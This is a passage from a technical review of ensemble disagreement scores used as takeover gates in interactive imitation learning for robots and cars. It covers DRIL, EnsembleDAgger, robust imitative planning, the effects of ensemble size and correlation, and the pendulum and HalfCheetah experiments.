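When the learner chooses among a few buttons, the members output probabilities instead of numbers to average. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, the original DRIL paper, score an action by the variance of the probability that the members give it:

C(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (πₖ(a|s) − π̄(a|s))²

Here πₖ(a|s) is member k's probability of action a in state s, and π̄ is the members' average. The variance is at most 0.25, reached when half the members give the action probability 1 and the other half give it probability 0. In a toy problem with two actions, Brantley and colleagues model the members' probabilities in an unvisited state as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083.

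They also prove a bound on the extra cost of a learner trained with this score. The bound depends on the least disagreement over any action in any state outside the demonstrated region. In the toy problem that minimum is 1/12, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But the bound becomes useless if the learner can reach even one undemonstrated state where the members agree. A button that every member gives a probability close to zero has the same effect, because the variance of those probabilities is tiny.

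A takeover gate may also need a score for the state as a whole. Later versions of query by committee offer two:

- Vote entropy counts how many members prefer each action. If vₐ is the share of members that prefer action a, the score is −Σₐ vₐ log₂ vₐ. It is zero if all members prefer the same action, and one bit if they split evenly between two.
- Divergence from the consensus compares each member's probabilities with the members' average and takes the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members' own.

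The difference shows up at the amber light, where five members estimate the probability that the expert brakes.

| Probability of braking, by member | Vote entropy | Variance | Divergence from consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.97 bits | 0.002 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 bits | 0.19 | 0.69 bits |

In both rows, three members vote to brake and two to drive on, so the vote entropy is the same. In the first row, the members agree that the expert brakes about half the time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, so calling the expert would help little. In the second row, the members make confident and opposite predictions, which suggests a lack of data. The variance and the divergence are both far higher in the second row, so either is a better trigger than vote entropy if the members' probabilities are reasonably accurate. Vote entropy is still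 useful if the members output only a chosen action.

Entropy does not depend on which actions are in dispute. Heo and colleagues show this for a related signal in a single network, whose router divides control among five parts, one for each phase of the pushing task. They divide the entropy of the router's weights by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A router that gives 0.475 each to the current phase and the next one, and splits the rest evenly, has an entropy of 0.567. The entropy is the same if the second 0.475 goes to a phase much later in the task, although the first case is an ordinary handover between phases and the second is probably an error. Vote entropy has the same limitation, since a split between braking gently and braking hard scores as high as the same split between braking and accelerating.

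### Action sequences and whole plans

Many recent policies predict a sequence of actions, or chunk, instead of one action at a time. Heo and colleagues' policies predict 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and make new predictions before the previous ones run out. Several predictions for the same moment therefore exist, made at different times, and they can be compared without an ensemble:

D = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − ā‖²

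Here n is the number of overlapping predictions for the next motion, aⱼ is one of them, and ā is their average. This score needs only one network, but it measures whether the policy keeps changing its plan, not whether its training data covered the state. A policy that makes the same wrong prediction at every step scores zero. A threshold chosen for this score also can't be reused for the ensemble score, which would be three times as large for three identical sets of predictions.

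Heo and colleagues' ensemble score compares only the next motion, which covers 0.05 seconds. If two members agree on that motion but would pass a cup on opposite sides a second later, the score stays low until their paths separate. Comparing later steps would reveal the disagreement sooner, but small differences between members tend to add up along a sequence, so those steps would need less weight or a higher threshold.

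Members can also judge plans instead of proposing actions. In robust imitative planning, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, each member is a model of how likely the expert would be to drive a given route through the current scene. A planner searches for a good route, all the members rate it, and the score is the variance of their ratings:

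u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y|x)]

Here y is the planned route, x is what the car observes, and qₖ(y|x) is member k's probability density for that route. In the AdaRIP version, the car asks the expert to drive when the score exceeds a threshold, and the expert's route becomes new training data.

Because the ratings are logarithms, the score depends on the ratios between the members' likelihoods. If four members rate a plan at −2 and the fifth at −12, the fifth's likelihood is about 22,000 times lower than the others', and the variance is 16. If all five rate a plan at −50, the variance is zero, even though the ratings imply that the expert would almost certainly not drive it. A gate based on this score alone would let the car proceed, so it seems sensible to check the average rating too.

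The score measures disagreement about a single plan. If some ensemble members would pass a parked van on the left and others on the right, their proposed actions differ widely, but they may all rate the left-hand route as acceptable. The planner can then choose that route without calling the expert.

Filos and colleagues tested whether the score can predict crashes in a driving simulator. For each of two methods, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds before it. The variance of the ratings was a useful warning signal, but a single model's rating was not. The two methods use different planners and crashed in different scenes, so the result supports the ensemble approach as a whole more than it supports this formula.

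### Smoothing over time

A raw score can jump above the threshold for a single step and then drop back, so Heo and colleagues smooth their router's entropy in two ways. They average it over the last five steps, a quarter of a second at 20 steps per second, and they request a correction only after the average has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive steps. In replays of 50 recorded runs for each of two shelves, smoothing reduced the number of times the signal switched on from 314 to 170 for one shelf and from 250 to 106 for the other. Every run still contained at least one request. Smoothing removes brief fluctuations, but it does not help when the signal stays high without a need for correction.

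Averaging the score over five steps reduces the standard deviation of independent fluctuations by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and preserves a sustained rise, but it delays the request for takeover. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 and stays there. The running average reaches 0.52 on the second high step, and the request follows on the sixth, a quarter of a second after the jump. That delay is negligible for a slow robot arm in free space, but a car at 20 meters per second covers 5 meters in that time, which could be fatal in traffic.

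The combination can also call the expert after a single spike if the score has no upper limit. A very large spike keeps the five-step average above the threshold for the five steps in which the average includes it, which is just long enough to satisfy the second rule. In the gripper example, one step with a score of 0.33 among steps of 0.0125 produces an average of about 0.08, so with a threshold of 0.05, one gripper command from one member would still call the expert. Requiring the raw score to stay high for several steps would prevent this, as would using the median of the last five scores instead of the average.

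### Comparisons on a fixed ensemble

To find the best trigger, researchers would need to train one ensemble, change only the formula for the disagreement score, and compare misses and false alarms at the same number of expert requests. No study of takeover gates appears to have done this. Two experiments come close, but neither compares scores as triggers for calling an expert.

Brantley and colleagues trained the learner with either the raw variance as its cost or a clipped version that is −1 below a threshold and +1 above it. With three demonstrations, the learner scored 287 in the Atari game Breakout using the clipped cost and 71 using the raw one. The clipped cost also did better in Space Invaders and BeamRider. Brantley and colleagues attribute this to raw costs always being positive, so the learner may end the game early to stop them accumulating. This doesn't matter for a gate, which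 compares the disagreement score with a threshold anyway.

Filos and colleagues varied whether the planner chose a route by the best, average or worst of the members' ratings. They trained on one simulated town and tested on road layouts not found there.

| Rating used to choose the route | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
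| Worst | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The figures are the share of trips completed without an infraction, each based on 40 to 70 trips. Using the most optimistic rating was clearly worse than the alternatives on roundabouts, but the difference in results between using the average and using the worst rating was small relative to the reported errors, except perhaps on hills. How the ratings are combined can therefore affect driving substantially, but the experiment used the same variance formula for the alarm throughout.

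## Ensemble size and diversity

Using a disagreement score assumes that the ensemble members are a representative sample of the policies that fit the demonstrations. But ensembles usually have only a few members, which are more similar to each other than a representative sample would be. Having few members makes the score noisy, so it can fall below the takeover threshold by chance. The members' similarity makes the score too low on average, and adding members does not correct that.

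### Sizes in use and their cost

Most takeover gates have used ensembles of three to ten members. Menda and colleagues used ten on the pendulum, but five on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, to save simulation time. They note that larger ensembles estimate the learner's uncertainty more accurately. Five has since become common. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) proposes a gate without an ensemble and compares it with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, each with five members.

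| Study | Task | Members | Each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menda and colleagues | Pendulum | 10 | Four hidden layers of 32 to 64 units |
| Menda and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 5 | Five hidden layers of 16 units |
| Hoque and colleagues | Threading a ring over a peg | 5 | Two hidden layers of 256 units |
| Hoque and colleagues | Routing a cable, from images | 5 | Five convolutional and four ordinary layers |
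| Cai and colleagues | Simulated driving | 5 | Two hidden layers of 256 units |
| Heo and colleagues | Pushing a cube along a shelf | 3 | An image encoder with five action heads |

Training time, memory and the computation at each control step all grow in proportion to the number of members. On HalfCheetah, each of seven rounds of data collection ended with 2,000 passes through the data for each of five networks, a total of 70,000 passes compared with 14,000 for a single network. The added computation is manageable because the networks are small. A peg-threading network has about 80,000 weights, and a graphics processor can run five of them in parallel with little delay.

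Cai and colleagues object that training an ensemble harms learning efficiency. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because their proposed gate replaces both the signal and the ensemble, and they never vary the number of ensemble members.

### How far off a small ensemble can be

Suppose that the action has one component, and that in a certain state the members' actions are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ². The gate estimates σ² from K members as

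V = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (aₖ − ā)²

The quantity (K − 1)V/σ² then follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of K − 1 independent squared standard normal variables. If σ² is twice the threshold, the gate fails to trigger when V is below σ²/2, which means the chi-squared variable is below (K − 1)/2. With three members, this happens with probability 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%. The same calculation gives the probability that the gate triggers when σ² is only half the threshold.

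| Members | True variance twice the threshold, score below it | True variance half the threshold, score above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 16% |
| 3 | 39% | 14% |
| 5 | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.6% |

Some scores divide by K instead of K − 1, as *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* does. If the threshold stays the same, this raises the first error to 53% for three members, 36% for five and 17% for ten. Choosing the threshold for the same ensemble avoids this bias but doesn't reduce the noise in V. The standard deviation of V is √(2/(K − 1)) times σ², which is 71% of the true value for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members.

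Actions with several components can reduce the noise. Heo and colleagues' score sums over six motion components. If the members disagreed equally and independently about all six, a three-member ensemble would miss a variance of twice the threshold only 8% of the time, because the chi-squared variable would have 12 degrees of freedom instead of 2. If they disagreed about only one component, the figure would be 39% again. Real robot arms probably fall in between.

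Small ensembles can also miss disagreement about a gripper that is either open or closed, which a normal distribution models poorly. Suppose an arm is holding a glass over a stone floor, and a fifth of all the policies that training could have produced would let go. Three independent members would all keep the gripper closed 51% of the time, five members 33% of the time, and ten members 11% of the time. When all members agree, the gripper adds nothing to the disagreement score.

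Smoothing the score over time or waiting for several high readings does not remove the error, because each member is a fixed function whose action usually changes little between neighboring states. If three members happen to choose nearly the same action at one step, they will probably still do so 0.05 seconds later. If new members were drawn at every step, the score would stay below the threshold for five steps in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with close to 39% for a fixed ensemble. The robot will also miss the same state on every run until engineers retrain the members from new random weights, and the new ensemble may have different blind spots.

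### Errors that members share

The calculation so far assumes independent members. Suppose instead that, over many states of a similar kind, each member's action differs from the expert's by an error with mean zero and variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Each error then splits into two parts:

aₖ − a* = c + uₖ

Here a* is the expert's action, c is an error common to all the members, with variance ρσ², and uₖ is member k's own error, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The members' average contains c as well, so c cancels when the score subtracts the average from each action. Only the individual errors remain, and the expected score is

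E[V] = σ²(1 − ρ)

The expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ) for any number of members, where σ² is the variance of each member's error and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. Adding members makes the estimate of σ²(1 − ρ) more precise but brings it no closer to σ². At ρ = 0.8, disagreement misses four fifths of the error variance.

If each member's steering angle is typically off by 10 degrees, σ² is 100. If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.8, the expected variance among the members is 20, which corresponds to a spread of 4.5 degrees. The error of their average action has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), where K is the number of members. For five members this is 84, so the car typically steers about 9 degrees wrong while the members' actions are fairly close together. With a thousand members, it would still typically be off by 8.9 degrees.

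Correlation between members also makes sampling error more likely to cause a missed state. If the error variance is ten times the threshold, five independent members miss the state less than 2% of the time. At ρ = 0.8, the expected score falls to twice the threshold, and the five members miss the state 26% of the time.

A correlation that is the same in every state does less harm than these figures suggest, because engineers can lower the threshold to compensate. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which switches between policies for a robot in a chemistry laboratory, hypothesizes that the variance among members rises in proportion to their squared error as the robot leaves the expert's states. The formula implies this proportionality if ρ is constant, but if ρ varies, the score can rank states wrongly. For example, a state with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2 has an expected score of 0.8, whereas one with σ² = 3 and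 ρ = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.6. The gate would therefore call the expert to the first state before the second, although the first is safer.

Engineers can estimate ρ in familiar states by using held-out demonstrations to calculate 1 minus the ratio of the members' average variance to their average squared error. The estimate will be too high if the expert is inconsistent, because random variation in her actions counts as an error that all members share. It also covers only the states she visited, and the gate matters most in states she didn't visit.

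### What makes members alike, and some remedies

The members of an ensemble all learn from the same demonstrations, so they share the same gaps and misleading patterns. If the expert happened to turn left whenever a shadow fell on the table, every member may learn to turn left when it sees a shadow. Some ensembles rely only on independent training to make their members differ. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), for example, trains several diffusion policies (models that produce actions by gradually removing noise) on identical data.

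How much the members of a bootstrapped ensemble differ depends on whether engineers resample state-action pairs or whole demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues resample pairs. Their peg-threading data contains 2,687 pairs from 30 demonstrations, or about 90 per demonstration, and each member receives about 57 distinct pairs from each. Neighboring pairs are nearly identical, so those 57 cover almost the same path as all 90, and each member is in effect trained on all 30 demonstrations. If they resampled whole demonstrations, each member would miss about 11 of the 30. The members would then differ much more in states that only a few demonstrations cover, though each would probably also be a worse policy.

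Policies that work from images first use an encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers. Hoque and colleagues gave each ensemble member its own encoder in their cable-routing networks. The encoder's convolutional layers hold about 92% of each network's 143,000 weights, so sharing them among five members would have cut the total from 717,000 weights to 192,000.

Sharing an encoder is risky because it may discard whatever the training task did not require. If it maps a glass cup and a metal cup to the same numbers, every member's later layers receive the same input for both, so their disagreement cannot reveal that the glass cup is new. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li et al., 2026) describes this problem for the last layer of large robot policies, where the features may keep only what the next action requires. Separate encoders may discard different things,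 which turns part of the common error c into individual errors that the score can detect. This cannot happen if every encoder started from the same pretrained network.

Networks with the same architecture tend to extrapolate in similar ways, which may be why independently trained graph networks converged to nearly the same function. Mixing architectures could make the ensemble more diverse, but the members may then differ in accuracy, and the weakest could keep the disagreement score high even in familiar states.

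**Random prior functions.** Osband and colleagues proposed adding to each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The output of member k is

aₖ(s) = fₖ(s) + β pₖ(s)

where fₖ is the trainable network, pₖ is the fixed random one, and β sets its scale. During training, fₖ learns to cancel the random part in the recorded states, but the random part shows through elsewhere, much as the random starting weights do.

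Random priors are independent between members by design, so the disagreement they add reflects only individual error. They help in states far from the data. In states that look familiar, they do little about a mistake all the trainable networks share, such as steering by the shadow. Their scale β is also arbitrary. A larger β raises the score away from the data without any new evidence that those states are dangerous, and fₖ has to cancel a larger prior in the recorded states.

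**Training members to differ.** Engineers can also reward disagreement directly. They collect states for which they have no expert actions and train the members on

loss = imitation error on demonstrations − λ × disagreement on unlabeled states

with some upper limit on the second term, since the members could otherwise lower the loss forever by moving apart. The remaining difficulty is where to find the unlabeled states. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues point out that one existing method trains extra features on a set of unfamiliar inputs, and that a pretrained policy comes with no such set. A robot's own runs are a cheap source. ThriftyDAgger already stores the states in which the robot acted by itself, and does not use them for imitation. But the robot handled many of those states correctly, and training the members to disagree there would produce false alarms. States from failed runs alone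 would be a better choice, at the price of having to let the robot fail.

Kobayashi's training rule also preserves some spread, but only in the demonstrated states.

Most of these remedies can make individual members less accurate, which matters if the robot executes their average action. In Heo and colleagues' ensemble, one policy acts and the others only score. Engineers could diversify the scoring members of such an ensemble without harming the acting policy, although inaccurate scoring members would still raise the score needlessly.

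### Experiments on size and diversity

Takeover studies have generally chosen one ensemble size and kept it. Menda and colleagues used ten members on one task and five on another, so their results do not show what the extra five contributed. An ablation in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) tests the ensemble more directly. The paper's student learns by trial and error, and a possibly imperfect teacher takes over based on an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of actions. The ensemble was important to performance, whereas the variance threshold in the takeover rule had little influence. This supports using an ensemble but does not indicate how large it should be. The networks also estimate future reward instead of imitating an expert.

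*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) compared ensembles of three and five cloned policies with a single policy on four simulated tasks, under three ways of sampling the training data. Performance generally improved with more members, except when the data was split into separate portions, which leaves each of five members only a fifth of the examples. Five members that each saw all the data in a different order did best on every task, which is consistent with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' preference for full data over the bootstrap. But the experiment measured how well the averaged policy performed the tasks. The best ensemble for that may not be the best for triggering expert takeover, because members trained on identical data probably have more highly correlated errors than members trained on separate data.

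*POETS* (2026) measured diversity directly in an ensemble of language-model policies. All the members share one pretrained model, and each has its own small adjustment to the last layer, called a LoRA head. The rank of a head limits how many independent directions it can change. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased the divergence between the members' predictions. Each member also gives the training examples random weights that average 1, and ignores about 37% of the examples, as a bootstrap sample would. Removing these weights made the ensemble less diverse. The bootstrap may therefore be worth the loss of accuracy when members share nearly everything else. The benefit was a better search for good answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting danger.

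*Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) trained an agent to navigate mazes, choosing practice goals on which several value networks disagreed. The default was three networks, and changing the number made no significant difference. The paper concludes that its method does not need extremely accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. That is plausible for choosing goals, since a poor choice wastes only one practice run, but a gate that misses a dangerous state may not get another chance to call the expert.

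Researchers have studied this question in more detail in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. An ensemble of value networks discourages the agent from choosing actions that the records do not cover. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found that adding value networks and trusting the lowest estimate beat existing methods on various tasks. They then added a training term that pushes the networks to respond differently to small changes in the action. This added diversity let them reach strong results with as few as a tenth of the networks.

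Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, examined how value networks become correlated during training. Many methods train every network toward a common target computed from the whole ensemble. They showed that this can make the agent effectively optimistic about actions it should avoid, and that networks with entirely separate targets did much better on difficult maze tasks. Approximations that do not give every member a full network did not perform as well as the separate networks. Cloned policies have no such targets, since each imitates the expert's recorded actions, but the result for these approximations suggests caution about sharing layers to save memory.

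But evidence from novelty detection suggests that a more diverse ensemble is not automatically a better detector. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers and found that diversity, however they measured it, contributed little to an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. Diversity mostly tracked how much a single larger network would improve on one member, and such a network could match the ensemble. This fits Dern and colleagues' later analysis, in which disagreement reflects what a larger model would do differently. A gate may still benefit from diversity, because it uses the spread between members directly, while these comparisons judged the ensemble's combined predictions.

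### Ensembles of large pretrained policies

Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. The compute needed for each extra ensemble member is a serious obstacle with these models. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, point out that every additional policy needs its own pretraining, further training in each round of data collection, and computation each time the gate uses a score. Ensembles therefore typically have two members. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model would take less compute, but the copies would share any errors left over from pretraining.

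These models often produce actions by flow matching. They start from random noise and move it toward an action in T small steps, and the network outputs the velocity at each step. If two members start from different noise, their actions can differ for that reason alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this by starting both members from the same noise and comparing their velocities at each point along the first member's path. Keller and colleagues report that a two-member score based on these velocity differences tracked task success better than six alternatives in earlier work by Römer and colleagues. When the score guided the choice of new demonstrations, the robot needed at least 22% fewer than with the other strategies tested.

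Two members were enough, which seems to conflict with the 52% error in the table above. Averaging probably explains part of the discrepancy. The policy Keller and colleagues tested outputs 50 actions of seven numbers each, so one score can combine many differences, and ranking whole tasks requires much less precision than a decision at a single step. They found that the standard evaluation mainly rewards recognizing which tasks the demonstrations cover and only weakly tests the ranking of situations within a task. A takeover gate has to distinguish situations within a task, often from a single moment.

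Several recent methods derive disagreement from one trained policy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) perturbs a single model several times and measures how much the resulting actions differ, which requires no further training. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues vary only the last layer. They estimate how strongly the training data constrains its weights and treat each plausible setting of those weights as a member. These members take little compute, so ensemble size need not be a problem. In a two-dimensional toy example, they used 4,000 members as the reference. But all the members share every layer below the last, so adding more removes sampling noise without correcting the errors they share. To recover some of the lost information, they feed the last layer additional features that the policy already computes from its observations.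 This improved the uncertainty estimates without retraining the policy or changing its actions.

Their analysis also shows that it is important to keep each member's weights fixed while it produces an action. An earlier method, BayesDiff, in effect treats the weights as newly drawn at each of the T steps. Each step contributes a deviation proportional to 1/T. With fixed weights, these deviations tend to add up to a total that does not shrink as T grows, whereas with new weights at each step they would partly cancel, and the variance would be proportional to T × (1/T)², or 1/T. In the toy example with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the true variance, and doubling the number of steps halved its estimate. A gate using that score would become less sensitive whenever engineers added steps to make the action calculation more precise.

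Keller and colleagues use a single policy instead of an ensemble. They score the current scene by comparing the policy's internal representation of it with those of its training demonstrations, using the variance formula of a Gaussian process. This score was competitive with two-policy ensembles at ranking tasks by failure rate and at choosing demonstrations. It was up to about 44 times faster to set up in each round and up to about 50 times faster to compute. Like an ensemble with a shared encoder, it still depends on the representation separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

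## The EnsembleDAgger rule and its experiments

EnsembleDAgger runs the DAgger loop with a gate that checks two conditions at every step. Let ā(s) be the average of the ensemble members' actions in state s, which serves as the learner's action. Let a*(s) be the expert's action and V(s) the variance of the members' actions. The learner acts only if

‖ā(s) − a*(s)‖² ≤ τ and V(s) ≤ χ

and otherwise the expert acts. Zhang and Cho introduced the limit τ on the discrepancy, and Menda and colleagues added the limit χ on the disagreement score.

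The gate determines only whether the robot carries out the learner's action or the expert's. The rest of the loop is unchanged, so the expert still labels every state of the run, including those where the learner acted.

### What each limit does alone

Four kinds of state show how the limits divide the work.

| State | τ alone | χ alone | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree, and their average is close to the expert's action | Learner | Learner | Learner |
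| Members agree on a wrong action | Expert | Learner | Expert |
| Members disagree, but their average happens to be right | Learner | Expert | Expert |
| Members disagree, and their average is wrong | Expert | Expert | Expert |

Without χ, the gate responds only to the size of the learner's error in the current state. Suppose an expert driver steers back by 2 degrees for every meter the car has strayed from the middle of the road, while the learner always steers straight. If the gate tolerates a difference of 5 degrees, the expert takes over once the car is 2.5 meters from the middle. That is soon enough if the nearest wall is 10 meters from the middle, but too late if the wall is only 2 meters from it.

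Without τ, the learner can deviate from the expert by any amount as long as the ensemble members agree. If all of them have learned to turn left at a shadow, the car turns left even if the expert would not. Menda and colleagues expected this to matter less than losing χ, because members that agree have usually been trained on similar states and are therefore also close to the expert.

Only the χ condition can be checked without the expert's action. Menda and colleagues remark that the gate needs to query the expert only where this condition (V ≤ χ) holds. But where it fails, the expert has to act, so the full rule needs an expert action at every step. Menda and colleagues were not trying to reduce queries during a run, and their experts were programs. Without the τ condition, the expert does not need to act until V exceeds χ.

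Later papers often use the name EnsembleDAgger for this reduced version. Cai and colleagues list it among methods in which the robot requests help when the variance of its actions is high. Oh and Matsubara (2024) also ran it on disagreement alone in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*. Results reported for EnsembleDAgger may therefore come from a gate without τ's protection.

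The full rule is also awkward for a human expert. Kelly and colleagues argue that a person whose commands take effect only some of the time perceives a lag in the controls and changes her behavior to compensate. They add that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself.

Menda and colleagues present the two fixed limits as a simple approximation to a smoother rule, in which the tolerated discrepancy shrinks as disagreement grows. They experimented with a tolerance inversely proportional to the disagreement score V. With a tolerance of 0.01/V, for example, the rule would allow a squared discrepancy of 1 when V is 0.01, but only 0.1 when V is 0.1. They preferred two separate limits because these are easier to interpret. The drawback is an abrupt cutoff at χ, since a state just below it gets the full tolerance τ and a state just above it gets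 none.

### From familiarity to safety

Neither limit measures how close the robot is to an accident. The case for using disagreement as a safety signal is an argument in four steps:

1. The expert avoids failure states and rarely comes near them.
2. States unlike the demonstrated ones are therefore more likely to be close to failure.
3. The members disagree in unfamiliar states, so disagreement can stand in for closeness to failure, which the gate cannot observe.
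4. Near a failure state, only small deviations from the expert's action are safe, so the learner should have less freedom where disagreement is high.

Kelly and colleagues note that lack of data alone is likely to make the learner do badly in unfamiliar states. By the four-step argument, a mistake there is also likely to have worse consequences.

The second step depends on the surroundings. Suppose an expert drives a robot along a hall 10 meters wide, always within 1 meter of the center line, and any position less than 1 meter from a wall is dangerous. The familiar strip is 2 meters wide, and 2 of the other 8 meters are dangerous. A gate that keeps the learner within the familiar strip would avoid all the danger, but three quarters of the positions it rules out are harmless.

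If the hall is only 3 meters wide and the expert uses the same 2-meter strip, half of that strip is less than 1 meter from a wall. The ensemble members were trained on plenty of data there and agree, so the gate leaves the learner in control in dangerous positions.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that some environments have bottleneck states, where the expert must often pass close to unsafe states to reach the goal. They leave separating safety from familiarity to future work. Disagreement is likely to be lowest at a bottleneck. If 30 demonstrations start at different places on a table and all end at the same peg, the ensemble members train on 30 examples of the last few centimeters but perhaps only one or two of each starting area. Oh and Matsubara later observed that a gate based on disagreement alone triggered no requests for help in narrow passages, even when a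 collision was imminent.

The limit τ offers some protection at a bottleneck because it catches deviations from the expert that the ensemble members share. But a τ strict enough for inserting a peg with a millimeter of clearance would hardly ever let the learner act in open space.

The argument also assumes that the expert mostly prefers one action in each state. No formula connects τ and χ to the probability of failure, which Menda and colleagues say they aim to constrain, so engineers have to choose both limits by trial or estimate them from data.

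### The pendulum experiments

Menda and colleagues first compared the two limits, each used alone, on a simulated inverted pendulum. A state consists of an angle and an angular speed, so they could plot every state in which a gate would let the learner act. They call these states the permitted set. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks, and the expert was a control formula. The motor's torque was limited to between −1 and 1, so even the expert could stabilize the pendulum only from some starting states, which make up its basin of attraction.

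τ and χ limit different quantities, so setting them equal would not make a fair comparison. Instead, both gates had permitted sets of equal volume, measured as a share of a grid of states with angles from −π to π and speeds from −5 to 5. Before each round of data collection, a binary search found the τ and χ that gave this volume. The volume grew by a fixed amount each round, since the learner had more data. Within each round, both gates started from the same state.

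Under the disagreement rule, the permitted set clustered around the states in the training data. The learner controlled the pendulum until it reached the edge of this familiar region, and then the expert took over. Under the discrepancy rule, the permitted set was scattered across the state space, and less of it lay near the training data. Some patches were in dangerous regions, where the learner's torque matched the expert's by chance.

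Such matches are hard to avoid when the action has only one component. If the learner's torque is 0.3 too high in one state and 0.2 too low in another, and both policies are continuous, the learner's and expert's torques must be equal somewhere in between, whether or not the training data cover that state. Chance agreement should be much rarer for robots with more action components. If each of six components agreed by chance in 10% of unfamiliar states, independently of the others, all six would agree in one state in a million. The pendulum therefore probably exaggerates this weakness of the discrepancy rule.

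A chance match is harmless in the exact state where it occurs, because the learner does what the expert would do, but in the surrounding states the learner can be wrong by up to √τ at every step and still keep control. The scattered patches also make the collected data less useful for learning. Because the total volume of permitted states is fixed, permitting states far from the data leaves fewer near it, and the learner rarely got to carry the pendulum away from the expert's path. Menda and colleagues judged the resulting data to be not much more informative than behavior cloning data, a qualitative comparison based on plots of three rounds.

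In a second experiment, they fixed the limits in advance, as an engineer would have to with a real robot. They ran six rounds, repeated the experiment 30 times, and counted a run as a failure if it left the expert's basin of attraction.

| Gate | Largest permitted error or spread, in units of torque | Failures | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, χ = 0.001 | Standard deviation of 0.03 among members | None in any round or repetition | Best |
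| Discrepancy, τ = 0.05 | Error of 0.22 | Some | Worst |
| Discrepancy, τ = 0.1 | Error of 0.32 | More than with τ = 0.05 | Better than with τ = 0.05 |

Learning here is the share of grid states from which both the expert and the learner, each acting alone, could stabilize the pendulum. A tighter τ reduced failures but also reduced learning, while the disagreement rule did better on both measures.

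In this experiment, the discrepancy rule's permitted sets were many times larger than the disagreement rule's, so its learner could act in many more states, and an error of 0.32 is almost a third of the maximum torque. Some of the disagreement rule's safety may therefore come from a stricter limit rather than a better signal. Strictness does not easily explain why the disagreement rule's learner also improved faster, since a gate that rarely lets the learner act tends to collect data close to the expert's own path. The absence of failures also does not rule out a moderate risk. If 10% of repetitions contained a failure in the long run, 30 in a row without one would still happen about 4% of the time.

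The pendulum experiments did not include a gate with both limits.

### The HalfCheetah experiment

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional simulated robot that runs on two legs. Its state consists of 18 numbers and its action of six. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for moving away from the starting point. In each of seven rounds, Menda and colleagues collected one run of at most 100 steps and retrained the five networks on all the data so far. The expert's actions were partly random, but each network predicted a single action because networks that do so are easier to train.

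They compared 15 gates and kept the limits constant through all seven rounds:

- five with the disagreement limit alone, with χ at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5;
- five with the discrepancy limit alone, with τ at 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5;
- five with both limits, pairing each χ with a τ ten times as large.

With a ratio of ten, the two limits were about equally responsible for stopping the learner in the first round.

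Menda and colleagues scored each gate on the reward the learner earned alone and on the reward the learner and expert earned together under the gate. Both scores were averages over 20 runs, summed over the seven rounds. They measured each gate 100 times and reported means and standard errors.

A lenient limit lets the learner visit and learn from more states, but its mistakes lower the joint score. When the gates reduced the joint score by the same amount, the disagreement rule produced the higher-scoring learner across the range tested. This fits the pendulum result. This task has six action components, so chance agreement should be rare, and the advantage probably doesn't depend on the scattered patches seen in the pendulum plots.

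Gates with both limits always had a higher joint score than gates with only one of them at the same value, as expected, because adding a condition can only give the expert more control. The learner's own score improved slightly over the disagreement rule at τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, but the combined gates were not better in every case. Five of the 25 possible pairs of τ and χ values were tested, all with the same ratio, so a different ratio might have done better or worse.

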